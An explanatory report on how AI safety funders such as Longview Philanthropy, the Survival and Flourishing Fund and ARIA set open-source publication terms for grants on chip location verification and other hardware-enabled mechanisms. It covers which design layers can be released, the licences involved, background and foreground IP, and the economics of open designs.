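# Open-source terms in AI safety funding for hardware and research code

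## What does it mean to open-source a chip design or research code?

Open-source terms are grant conditions that require the recipient to publish the funded work and let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Research funders have long attached them to software. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, some funders now attach them to hardware too. Hardware is harder to open-source because a chip design consists of many files with many owners, and the grantee often has no right to publish some of them.

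Much of this hardware consists of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are changes to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that make it possible to verify or limit the chips' use. One example is location verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a regulator may want evidence that a chip sold to a data centre in one country has stayed there. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until June 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, favoured a method based on response times. Servers in known places send signals to the chip and time its replies. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that comes back over fibre within five milliseconds started no more than about 500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the position.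 The chip should sign each reply with its own secret key, because otherwise another computer closer to the server could answer for it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also covers offline licensing, in which a chip needs a current permit to run at full performance, and ways to verify how developers connect their chips and what they compute on them.

Longview strongly preferred applicants who would open-source their results. It was also willing to give non-dilutive grants, in which the funder takes no share of the company, to firms with a plan to sell the technology to chipmakers and AI developers. A small company that could build a location verifier would need to know exactly what it would be publishing before it could weigh such an offer.

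### What a release can contain

The outermost layer is research code, which consists of the scripts that run the servers, turn response times into distances and draw the graphs. The researchers' employer normally owns it. Outsiders with the same chips can download the code and repeat the experiment, but they cannot build a device from it.

The next layer down is firmware, the low-level code that controls a device's basic functions. Ownership is often split between the grantee, who writes one part, and the chip vendor, who supplies the rest. Even if all the firmware is released, outsiders may not be able to do much with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that would check an AI chip's use against agreed rules. The paper mentions in passing that devices with Secure Boot run only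 firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed. Anyone can compile the published code, but an existing device with Secure Boot will not run the result unless the manufacturer signs it.

Register-transfer level (RTL) code is the source code of a digital chip, from which design tools generate its circuits. The chip's designer owns the RTL, except for any blocks licensed from other firms. Anyone with the RTL can simulate the chip on an ordinary computer or load the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. This is good enough for studying the design and writing software for it.

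The physical layout is a geometric drawing of every layer of the finished chip, which the factory uses to make its masks. It is the file closest to the finished product and the one designers are least free to publish, because it usually contains the factory's confidential material. The grantee may not have produced the layout itself. The maker of the TROPIC01 security chip, for example, leaves this step to outside partners, according to Tropic Square's *FAQs*. Someone else with the layout could in principle order the same chip, but only from the same factory, and only if it accepted the order.

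Board schematics, which show how the chip connects to everything else on its circuit board, are the easiest hardware layer to reuse. The grantee usually owns them, and a stranger can order the board from a commercial manufacturer and buy the parts, as long as the parts are on sale. OpenTitan, for example, is an open-source root of trust, the part of a computer that checks all other code at start-up and holds the device's secret keys. Nuvoton makes an OpenTitan chip that Google uses in several products, but the *OpenTitan* page from lowRISC, the non-profit that looks after the project, warns that the chip is not an open-market part. A public schematic built around that chip would be of little use to someone who cannot get one.

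A secure enclosure is the housing that resists, reveals or responds to tampering. Its drawings belong to the grantee or to the contractor who designed it, and a workshop could make the box from them. The drawings may not be enough to reproduce the sensors, because a mesh that detects drilling also depends on materials and alarm thresholds that need not appear in a drawing. Designers may withhold such details. Tropic Square, for example, lets outsiders inspect much of its chip's design but keeps the positions of its laser and electromagnetic detectors secret.

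Test data is easy to forget and hard to replace. It includes testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a design and check the outputs. According to one project description in NLnet's *Hardware* list, a catalogue of grants by a foundation that funds open technology, verification takes up approximately 80% of the development cycle for digital logic. Designers can usually publish this material, as the OpenTitan project did. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) reports that the project's open testbenches cover more than 90% of the design, by both functional and code measures. Tests aren't enough to build a device, but without them, an outsider who changes a line of RTL has little way of knowing what broke.

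Signing keys are the one layer that no sensible release includes. The manufacturer holds the key that approves firmware, and each device holds a key that signs attestations, which are statements about the hardware and software it is running. Anyone with these keys could forge firmware approvals and attestations. Someone who rebuilds the device therefore has to create new keys, and nobody else has a reason to trust signatures made with them. A rebuilt location verifier can time signals correctly, but it proves nothing to a regulator until some authority agrees to recognise its key.

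A company can also open-source one layer of a system and keep the others closed. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described software from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, that estimates a chip's location from its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA has since launched its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest reported that NVIDIA put the agent that runs on customers' machines on GitHub as open source, while the service itself runs in NVIDIA's cloud. A data-centre operator can read the agent's code but cannot rebuild the cloud service from it.

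### Why published RTL is not a chip

Register-transfer level (RTL) code describes a chip's behaviour. A line of it might specify that the sum of two numbers goes into a certain register on the next clock tick, without specifying which transistors do the adding. To turn this code into a design a factory can make, design tools translate the behaviour into logic gates, pick a ready-drawn cell for each gate, place the cells and wire them together. Those cells fit one manufacturing process at one foundry, a factory that makes chips for outside customers. The foundry describes the process in a process design kit (PDK). *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (Shaji, 2026) lists the contents of a full kit as design rules, electrical data on the wiring, and measured characteristics of the logic cells and memory.

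Foundries usually share process design kits (PDKs) only under a non-disclosure agreement. UNIC-CASS's *Introduction to the PDKs* names closed kits and commercial design tools as the two main roadblocks to collaboration, because they keep designers from sharing a design even with their partners. *Croc* (2026) reports that courses that depend on these kits and tools need security and access-control systems that only a limited number of universities can offer.

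Ordinary RTL does not describe analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. lowRISC tells would-be manufacturers of OpenTitan that they will need an analog source of randomness, memories and power circuits from the foundry, and vendor-specific software, most of it commercial or closed. OpenTitan is a mature project with chips in production, so a grantee's first prototype is unlikely to be more open.

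High-performance chips need still more licensed tools and components. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz et al., 2025) describes Occamy, a 432-core processor for AI and scientific computing whose core logic is open RTL. To make it, the team used a Synopsys design tool, standard cells from Arm, a 12-nanometre GlobalFoundries process, and a memory controller and interface from Rambus. The memory interface alone takes up 25% of the layout of each compute chip. Anyone who downloads the RTL and wants to make the chip would have to license all of these or find substitutes. Some chips are open from end to end, but they are much smaller. Basilisk, the paper's example, has a single core.

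Part of the reason is that open process kits cover old processes. *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (2025) gives 180 and 130 nanometres as examples of what is available. When the Chinese foundry ICsprout released a 55-nanometre kit in October 2025, it was the most advanced open kit in the industry, but it was only a preview, and the foundry forbids its use for commercial mass production. Foundries lose little by opening an old process. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* predicted that the newest ones would stay "very closely guarded". A small security chip can use an old process, but circuits inside a leading AI chip share its silicon and so must use the same process as the rest of the chip. Cost is another reason. The European paper puts the cost of commercial tools and a production-ready design at from $5 million for a 130-nanometre chip to $725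 million for a 2-nanometre one.

For now, the practical compromise is to open the most important parts of a chip. Andrew "bunnie" Huang's security chip, the subject of bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, uses a 22-nanometre process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Huang published the design of everything that computes on data, but the framework that carries data between blocks, the USB interface and the analog parts remain closed. He guesses it could take more than a decade for fully open silicon to compete on price.

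### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

Copyright automatically gives the author control over copying code, RTL, schematics and drawings. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, maintains a family of open-hardware licences and reminds designers that putting files online without a licence gives nobody permission to copy them, change them or make hardware from them. Copyright does not cover making or selling the object itself. This limit matters less for electronics than for an object like a crowbar, CERN's example, which someone can copy just by examining one, because anyone who wants to make a circuit board will almost certainly copy the design files along the way and need permission for that. Many countries also protect chip layouts with a separate right.

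*The CERN Open Hardware Licence for FPGA Designs* (Serrano, 2026) defines a patent as a right that allows an inventor to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention. The right applies even against someone who copied nothing. A company could therefore publish every file of its location verifier under a generous copyright licence and still sue anyone who built one for patent infringement.

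A trade secret is commercially valuable information protected only by secrecy, such as a foundry's process kit or the position of Tropic Square's detectors. Publication permanently ends that protection. It can also prevent the company from getting a patent, because most countries refuse patents on inventions that are already public (the United States gives the inventor a one-year grace period). A grantee who wants both to publish and to hold a patent should file for the patent first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Make government-funded hardware open source by default* proposes a policy under which grantees could opt out of publication altogether for hardware they expect to patent.

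### Which licence fits which file

A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. Permissive licences let anyone reuse the work, including in closed products. Reciprocal licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes on the same terms.

Both kinds of licence began in software, and the reciprocal kind is hard to apply to hardware. Some of its duties depend on how programs link to one another, and Serrano points out that chip design has no equivalent. The GPL, the best-known reciprocal software licence, requires distributors to supply the "Corresponding Source". For an FPGA design, on a common-sense reading, that would include ready-made circuit blocks that come with the vendor's design tools, which designers cannot release because the vendor reserves all rights. CERN's reciprocal licences avoid this problem by exempting "Available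 Components", such as a resistor that anyone can buy or a block that ships with the tools.

| Licence | Written for | Duties when passing on a modified version | Patent permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Software | Keep the notice | None stated |
| Apache 2.0 | Software, though many chip designers use it | Keep notices, mark changed files | Yes; whoever sues over the work loses it |
| CC-BY | Documents and media | Credit the author, indicate changes | None |
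| Solderpad 2.1 | Hardware | As Apache 2.0 | As Apache 2.0 |
| CERN-OHL-P | Hardware | Keep notices, describe changes | Yes; whoever sues loses all rights under the licence |
| CERN-OHL-W | Hardware | Publish the modified design; separate parts behind a documented interface may stay closed | As CERN-OHL-P |
| CERN-OHL-S | Hardware | Publish the whole design, except Available Components | As CERN-OHL-P |

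For a grant that pays for hardware, a licence's patent terms probably matter most. AB Open's *solderpad hardware licence gets new release* notes that Apache 2.0 has patent provisions, unlike simpler licences such as MIT. CC-BY is a good choice for manuals, but CERN advises against using Creative Commons licences for designs because a designer could license the drawings and then sue over the device. A patent clause covers only patents that the licensor controls, so someone else's patent can still block the product. Going by the text in SPDX's *Solderpad Hardware License v2.1*, Solderpad adapts the wording of Apache 2.0 to hardware and adds rights in chip layouts, designs and databases. Users may ignore these additions and treat the work as licensed under plain Apache 2.0.

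The CERN licences differ in how much of a product the duty to publish covers. The strongly reciprocal licence (CERN, 2020) counts any larger work that includes the licensed design as a modification of it, so whoever ships the product must publish the larger work too. The weakly reciprocal licence (CERN, 2020) exempts "External Material", which connects to the design only through a documented interface. The permissive licence (CERN, 2020) lets a company put the design in a closed product as long as it passes on the notices.

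The strong version of the CERN licence does not exempt process kits and cell libraries, so a firm that made a custom chip from the design would have to publish files that its foundry forbids it to publish. CERN recommends the weak version to anyone who wants reciprocity and works with closed kits. If a funder insisted on the strong version for a chip on a modern process, hardly anyone could lawfully manufacture the design. Existing projects have avoided this problem. OpenTitan uses Apache 2.0, and Huang released the open parts of the Baochip under the weakly reciprocal CERN licence, according to Halfacree in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Prepares the "dabao," a Dev Board*.

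### What the grantee brought and what the grant paid for

A licence can only cover what the grantee has the right to license, so grant agreements often separate background IP, which the grantee already owned, from foreground IP, which the funded project creates. Suppose a company already sells a tamper-resistant enclosure, and the grant pays for a location protocol and new firmware. If the company must publish only the foreground IP, it can keep the enclosure design private. It could then comply in full and still release something that outsiders could not turn into a secure device. If the duty also covers background IP, the company must publish an enclosure design that the funder never paid for.

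Some of what the verifier needs may belong to neither party. For example, NVIDIA (2026) licenses its attestation suite under its own agreement, and a grantee whose verifier relies on that suite cannot change the terms. A non-dilutive grant lets the founders keep all their shares, but the value of those shares may still depend on which files the company has agreed to publish.

### Open source, published, auditable, free to use

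People often use "published" and "open-source" as if they meant the same thing, and a grant agreement that does so will cause trouble later. Anyone can read published files, but without a licence they may do little else with them.

A design is auditable if outsiders can inspect it, perhaps only on request or without any right to reuse it. Tropic Square, for example, offers documentation and source code for its TROPIC01 chip for audit without a non-disclosure agreement. But it also states in its FAQs that the chip's digital logic and firmware are not yet on GitHub, and that what is online would not be enough to replicate the silicon. That might satisfy a funder who cares only about inspection, but it would not satisfy one who wants other teams to build on the work.

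Calling a work open source means that anyone may use it for any purpose, change it, pass it on and sell products based on it. The Open Source Hardware Association maintains a definition for hardware, based on the older one for software. OpenTitan's RTL meets that definition even though most people cannot buy the chip.

"Free to use" refers only to price. For example, NVIDIA doesn't charge its data-centre customers for Fleet Intelligence, but it could start next year. By contrast, the copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so nobody can withdraw it for code already released under that licence.

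## What do funders require grantees to publish?

Funders' terms range from a stated preference for open results to a requirement to release everything under named licences, and one large call set no publication rule. The enclosure company from the earlier example would publish only its new location protocol and firmware under some of these terms, but under others it might have to argue for permission to keep its enclosure private.

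### A strong preference

Under Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which offered between $2 million and $10 million in total, applicants could largely decide what to publish. Longview judged proposals as a whole against eight criteria, one of which included a preference for open-source results. That criterion also required applicants to describe how they would share their research, including any code and hardware designs. A company could propose to keep its firmware closed, explain why, and still win funding on the other seven criteria, though it would start at a disadvantage.

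Longview did not name a licence either. A grantee could have met the preference with MIT or a strongly reciprocal licence, even though a chipmaker that depends on closed process kits could hardly use work released under the latter.

For location verification, Longview ideally wanted either an open-source implementation that others could build on or an organisation able to run the verification as a service for chip owners and data-centre operators. A company that offered the service could keep its software private and still be the kind of applicant Longview was looking for. Longview wanted a prototype with servers in strategic places, secure links to leading NVIDIA chips and accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. Including the service option makes sense because somebody has to set up and run those servers, even if the code is public.

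Organisations of any type and from any country could apply, as could individuals. Longview asked each applicant how the work would reach industry, and one acceptable answer was a commercial venture selling to chipmakers.

### A duty by default

The Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants in *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) that grants would by default require them to release all intellectual property as open source. A flexHEG combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure, and the parties to an agreement can update the rules that the processor checks. The fund specified CC-BY for open-access material and MIT plus Apache 2.0 for software, "as applicable". Naming both software licences normally means that the grantee offers both and each user picks one.

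The fund allowed exceptions and gave the example of tamper-evidence components, because publishing their design might make them less effective. Since this was only an example, an applicant could ask for other exceptions.

The clause refers to "all intellectual property" without separating background IP from foreground IP, so read literally, it could cover an enclosure that the company designed years before it applied. The fund may not have meant that, and the tamper-evidence exception would probably protect part of the enclosure anyway. Still, a careful company would want the grant agreement to settle this before it took the money.

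The fund suggested that a grantee who built a prototype might release a video of it working, an account of how to build it, and all the related digital files, especially software, firmware, schematics and gateware (the design that a user loads onto an FPGA). A grantee who did design work on paper could deliver a report instead. A small team would write and own most of these files. The fund wanted compelling prototypes within 12 months, which is too soon for most teams to manufacture a custom chip on a modern process, so few grantees would have been subject to a foundry's confidentiality rules, though a company that later turned its prototype into a product chip would be.

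The clause fits software better than hardware. It names no hardware licence, although a grantee could release RTL code under Apache 2.0, as OpenTitan does. Under CC-BY, a grantee that published a board's schematics could still enforce patents on the board, unless "all intellectual property" in the grant agreement included patents.

An applicant's location could also affect its duty to publish. Companies and individuals could apply only from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Charities elsewhere could apply too, but the fund warned that it might hold them to stricter open-source commitments than other applicants, or impose other legal restrictions, to satisfy American charity law.

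### Who received the flexHEG money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the results under the same title. The money came from two private donors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Blake Borgeson, and from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The figures are recommended awards, and the fund noted that some might fall through for practical reasons.

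| Recipient | Total | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earendil, LLC (two projects) | $1,342,000 | $1,229,000 | $0 | $113,000 |
| Amodo Design Ltd. | $1,229,000 | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 |
| TamperSec, Inc. | $461,000 | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 |
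| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, Inc. | $22,000 | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $4,099,000 | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec account for $3,032,000, or 74% of the total. All three appear to be companies, judging by their registered names. This is weak evidence, since the Center for AI Safety is also an "Inc." but is a non-profit. The other recipients are universities or research institutes.

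All of Tallinn's money went to those three companies and all of FLI's went to universities and non-profits, while Borgeson gave to every grantee. The fund did not explain the split. It may be because a charity has to take more care than a private donor when giving to businesses.

Some companies applied to this round despite the duty to publish, but nobody outside the fund knows how many others read the clause and decided not to apply, or which exceptions the successful applicants negotiated. Judging by its name, TamperSec works on the kind of component that the published exception covers, so much of its work might have been exempt.

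The list also gives the purpose of nearly every award as "general support". It names a project only for Earendil's two awards. Outsiders therefore have no description of what Amodo Design or TamperSec undertook to build, and no list of files to look for.

### ARIA's usual terms and its open calls

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a research funder sponsored by the British government. It normally lets recipients own any intellectual property they create with its money. If they license or assign that property to an organisation outside the UK, they owe ARIA a small royalty. If they sell products based on it, they must offer them to British government bodies at a price no higher than other customers pay. ARIA also limits the equity and royalties that an institution such as a university can take when it licenses the work to a start-up. These terms are meant for people who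 intend to sell something, and the enclosure company could accept them without changing its business much.

ARIA's open calls depart from this model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a £14.2 million call issued in February, required grantees to put software under both MIT and Apache 2.0, put everything else under CC-BY, and make a patent non-aggression pledge covering anything they patented. The call was part of a £59 million programme of the same name to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, and was for software that people and AI systems would use to write and check the mathematics. ARIA later used the same rule for much smaller sums in *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), which offered contracts of up to £20,000 for three-month projects and tells applicants that its open rule differs from the standard one.

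A non-aggression pledge is a promise not to use patents against people who use the work. It adds fairly little for software, because a user who wants patent permission can choose Apache 2.0. It matters much more for designs and documents under CC-BY. Somewhat oddly, ARIA asked for the pledge in calls that were mostly about software and research reports, while the flexHEG clause, which covered circuit boards, didn't include one.

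The current model is ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a February funding call. It is part of a £49.8 million programme on tools that let AI agents deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. Awards range from £100,000 to £3 million, and companies of any size can apply. Grantees must release all software they produce under both the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. They keep their background IP, and the open licence applies only to deliverables ARIA has paid for. In exceptional circumstances, they can ask to keep some results unpublished, and ARIA decides case by case.

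This clause is much safer for the enclosure company than the flexHEG one because it explicitly excludes the old enclosure. ARIA does not negotiate its standard terms, but it does negotiate each project's activities and milestones. Since the duty applies to the deliverables, a company's effort is best spent describing those precisely. Listing "location firmware" as the deliverable leaves much less room for argument about the enclosure than listing "a tamper-resistant location verifier".

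The position on hardware is less clear. The programme funds research on trusted hardware, including tamper-resistant sensors, but the licence rule refers to software. An applicant asked about projects whose outputs included datasets, protocols and a working prototype. ARIA replied in its published answers, also titled *Scaling Trust*, that ideally all of this would be open, as long as releasing it was ethically responsible. So a grantee must publish its firmware, but ARIA may only prefer, much as Longview does, that it publish its circuit board design.

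In two other answers relevant to companies, ARIA said it would rather fund new work than pay people to open-source work they already own, though it will consider doing so for a component that everyone could build on. It also repeated that the royalty applies when a grantee licenses ARIA-funded work to an organisation outside the UK. This seems to conflict with the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which already let foreign companies use the software for free. Presumably the royalty matters only when a grantee earns money from a separate deal, such as selling patent rights or a closed product built on the open code.

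ARIA has since moved the call to rolling applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the first quarterly cut-off. ARIA set a different rule for the programme's competition, the Arena, where entrants must open-source their agents only if they claim prize money. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme page lists Amodo Design, which appears in the flexHEG awards, as one of three organisations building the Arena with ARIA.

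### Publish the proof, own the code

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million cybersecurity call from May, splits the duty to publish in a way the others do not. It pays teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software and prove mathematically that it is secure. Each team writes a specification of what the software may and may not do, and a proof that the software stays within it. A small checking program can confirm the proof, so nobody has to trust the team or the AI system that found it.

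ARIA requires teams to openly publish all specifications and proofs. Teams own the software and any tools they make during the project. But if a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying the software within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software under an open or permissive licence.

Start-ups and established firms can apply, and ARIA's targets of interest include the chains of checks that devices use for booting and attestation. Firmware for a location verifier could plausibly qualify. The company would keep the right to sell it while outsiders checked the security claims, which seems good for both sides.

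The clause is unclear in two ways. A proof about a program usually refers to the program's code, and in some verification languages the two sit in the same file. A team might find it hard to publish one without revealing a good part of the other, and ARIA does not explain where the proof ends and the code begins. A company could also argue that a few sales meetings count as "steps toward commercialisation or deployment". ARIA's projects are due to finish by the end of November 2027, so for a project that runs to the end, nobody will find out how strictly ARIA reads that phrase until late 2028.

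### A closed call that ARIA cancelled

ARIA took nearly the opposite approach to the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. Its April 2025 call, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, described an £18 million award to a single organisation, which would adapt the most capable AI models to produce solutions with safety proofs. ARIA thought success would create capabilities with serious potential for misuse, so it wanted the work done in a secure environment, with measures to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even of specific ideas for algorithms.

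ARIA required applicants to propose their own intellectual property terms instead of setting a rule. Applicants had to explain how they would choose between a patent and a trade secret, when they would release an invention in the public interest, and how they would stop the work from passing to a spin-off or an exclusive licensee that did not share the original mission. They could start from ARIA's standard terms and argue for changes.

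For-profit companies could not receive the award, and neither could universities that wanted to host the work directly. ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. A company could still take part by setting up a separate British non-profit with its own board. The company could share its brand with the non-profit, fund it and license technology to it.

ARIA excluded companies from the call that involved secret work but welcomed them to the calls that required publication. This is sensible because it matters less who produces a result that everyone gets. When a result is kept secret, the funder has to trust whoever controls it, and an owner who wants profits is harder to trust.

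ARIA never made the £18 million award. It funded a handful of teams to prepare proposals, from a budget of £1 million, and the June version of its *Safeguarded AI* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October for the main award. ARIA then stopped the selection, and the archived entry in *Safeguarded AI* describes this part of the programme as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also thought that, more likely than not, he would have chosen none of the applicants.

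None of this is evidence that closed terms fail, because nobody worked under them. ARIA shifted its focus to the programme's open-source toolkit and later to cybersecurity. Its reason for also dropping a planned round for applications bears more directly on secrecy. On the current programme page, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it wrote that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A secure facility for such AI protects less if similar models are already on the internet.

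### The terms side by side

| Call | Duty to publish | Licence | Exceptions | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, hardware-enabled mechanisms, 2025 | Strong preference; applicants must explain how they will share results | None named | For location verification, a service provider is an alternative to open code | Anyone, from any country |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, flexHEGs, 2024 | All intellectual property, by default | CC-BY; MIT + Apache 2.0 | Tamper-evidence designs, for example | Companies and individuals in four countries; charities more widely |
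| ARIA, Safeguarded AI tools, February 2025 | All intellectual property that the project creates | CC-BY; MIT + Apache 2.0; patent pledge | None stated in the clause | Mainly software organisations; academia and non-profits also welcome |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI machine learning, April 2025 (cancelled) | None; applicants propose their own rule | None named | Not applicable | UK non-profits only |
| ARIA, Trust Everything, Everywhere, October 2025 | All intellectual property that the project creates | CC-BY; MIT + Apache 2.0; patent pledge | None stated in the clause | Individuals and all types of organisation |
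| ARIA, Scaling Trust, February 2026 | All software that the project produces | MIT + Apache 2.0 | Background IP; other results case by case | Individuals and all types of organisation |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI cybersecurity, May 2026 | Specifications and proofs; software only if the team does not use it | None named | Teams own their software and tools | Start-ups, industry and academia |

ARIA mainly funds work in the UK. In most of its calls, it can make exceptions for foreign applicants whose work would benefit the UK or the programme.

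### What happens if a grantee does not publish

A requirement to publish depends on the funder's ability to notice a breach and act on it. ARIA has some leverage during a project because it pays costs quarterly, after the grantee has incurred them, reviews progress every quarter, and can end an agreement over a material breach or a failure to make progress. But it does not tie payments to milestones, and most of the interesting files come at the end of a project, when there is little money left to withhold. After that, ARIA would have to rely on the contract. The cybersecurity call at least states a consequence that applies after the project ends.

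The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants to set clear completion conditions and delivery dates, and offered to consider extra money for finishing early. Any such bonus rewards publication only if the conditions include publishing the files. Otherwise, a grantee could collect it for a working prototype and postpone the release, and a small company might then never publish.

A sharing plan in a Longview grantee's proposal is a statement of intent, and becomes enforceable only if the grant agreement repeats it as a promise.

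Even a grantee who publishes on time can meet the terms without releasing enough for others to build on. The flexHEG examples of files to release include firmware and schematics but not testbenches or test results, without which outsiders will struggle to modify a design safely. When an applicant asked ARIA whether test data could accompany open-source code, ARIA replied that this would be great, so test data is welcome but optional. A funder who wants others to build on the work would do better to list the files it expects, including tests, and set a date for their release. It could also ask someone outside the project to rebuild the prototype from the published files before it makes the last payment.

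## Why do funders prefer results that anyone can use?

A funder that insists on publication will lose some good applicants, so it presumably expects a benefit. Longview Philanthropy said it preferred open source "to maximize impact", under a heading about diffusion, the spread of a result to people and organisations that did not produce it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted flexHEGs to be fully open so that outside auditors could check them and rival parties could trust them. It also hoped its funding round would make adoption easier for the firms that would make the hardware and for the governments or industry bodies that might require it. Neither funder explained why open results would spread further, but economists have been making that argument since the 1950s.

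### A design costs little to copy

A chip design may cost millions of dollars to create, but copying the files costs almost nothing, and any number of companies can use them at once. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that firms do too little basic research because much of the benefit goes to people who pay them nothing. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that charging for existing information keeps some people from using it, even though their use would cost nobody anything. Together, these arguments give funders a reason to pay for a design and then let anyone use it for free.

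In an invented example, a grant has paid for a location verifier that ten data-centre operators could use. Each would gain $300,000 from it but spend $200,000 integrating it with its own systems. If the design is free, each operator ends up $100,000 better off, so all ten adopt it and the total gain is $1 million. If the owner charges a licence fee of $150,000, each operator would lose $50,000 by adopting it, so none of them does and the owner earns nothing.

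No sensible owner would charge $150,000. At $90,000, all ten operators would still buy, and the total gain would still be $1 million, with most of it going to the owner. A fee does lasting damage when the operators differ and the owner has to charge them all the same price. Suppose five of the ten would gain $300,000 each instead of $100,000. Charging all ten $90,000 brings in $900,000, but charging $290,000 brings in $1.45 million from those five alone. The owner will choose the higher fee, and the other five will go without the $500,000 they could have gained between them.

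The loss is larger in AI safety because much of the benefit of a location verifier goes to people who neither make nor own AI chips. If each additional data centre with a verifier were worth $400,000 to the public in reduced smuggling, the public would lose another $2 million because five operators go without one. The owner has no reason to consider that loss when it sets the fee.

For hardware that mostly benefits outsiders, though, the licence fee may not be the main obstacle. An operator may gain little from proving to a regulator where its chips are. If it gained $150,000, it would turn down even a free design, because integration alone costs $200,000. Publication can remove the licence fee, but somebody would still have to pay operators to adopt the verifier or require them to.

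### Four ways to reach the chipmakers

Longview thought that if hardware-enabled mechanisms are ever deployed, major chipmakers may design and manufacture them. It listed four ways research outside those companies could still help, and required every applicant to pick at least one. Publication matters much more for some of these ways than for others.

Open publication matters most for targeted research that answers technical questions for future developers. For example, Longview wanted to know whether an attacker could extract the secret keys from a location verifier. Some of the people who will need the answer have not started working on the problem yet, so the researcher cannot send it to them privately. Such research also gives a commercial supplier little to sell.

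Protocols for using the mechanisms in software also need to be published. A protocol is a set of rules that two machines follow to communicate, so it works only if both implement it. If one company makes the chip and another runs the servers, both need the specification and permission under any patents that cover it, but each can write its own code.

The case for openness is mixed for proofs of concept, which Longview hoped would demonstrate feasibility and value to AI developers, chipmakers and policymakers. A company could convince a chipmaker at a private demonstration under a non-disclosure agreement. A policymaker who is thinking of requiring the technology has more reason to be suspicious, because the company demonstrating the prototype wants to sell it. Publishing the test method, the data and enough code for someone independent to repeat the measurements would help a great deal with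 that suspicion. Publishing detailed drawings of the enclosure would probably add less.

A commercial supplier may do better at building mechanisms for use in the near future. Longview wanted mechanisms that work on current NVIDIA chips, scale to clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and could be in use within one to five years. An operator with 100,000 chips will want support when an update breaks the mechanisms, and a permissive licence doesn't make up for firmware that nobody maintains.

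Publishing a design is quicker than licensing it privately, even though there are so few major chipmakers that a grantee could reach all of them with private licences. A chipmaker's engineers can read Apache-licensed code immediately, without waiting for lawyers as they would with a confidential design. The drawback is that the chipmaker may put the code into a closed product. Longview's mechanism would then be in real chips, but outsiders might not be able to inspect the result.

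### Duplicated work and single suppliers

An early 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would make government-funded hardware open by default. It would cover equipment that researchers build along the way as well as the final output. Weinberg (2024) described the original idea as "if the government pays for hardware it should be open source".

Weinberg gave four reasons. Laboratories waste money by building equipment that other laboratories have already built but never documented. The public should have access to what it paid for. Universities often judge researchers by their patents, but researchers could instead earn credit for open designs that other people adopt. Finally, outsiders can check a result more easily if they can build the same apparatus.

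For AI safety hardware, the argument about waste is probably the strongest of these. Longview pointed out that many hardware-enabled mechanisms will depend on the same building blocks, such as secure boot and protected storage for keys. If five teams each design their own, the funders pay five times. However, the proposal doesn't estimate how much duplication there is, and says only that the government likely pays for identical hardware repeatedly.

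*Derisking the Finance of Open Source Hardware Development* (Pearce, 2025) cites a review in which open scientific hardware saved an average of 87% compared with equivalent or lesser commercial tools. One of the paper's examples is a bottle roller, a machine that keeps laboratory bottles turning, which sells for $2,439.25. If a $100,000 grant produced an open design that laboratories could build for $244, the grant would pay for itself after 46 machines. An open bottle roller already exists, and its parts cost $150.

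Savings like these depend on being able to build the hardware from 3D-printed parts and standard electronics. A funder might see similar savings on a circuit board or a simple enclosure, but not on a secure processor, which nobody can make without paying a foundry.

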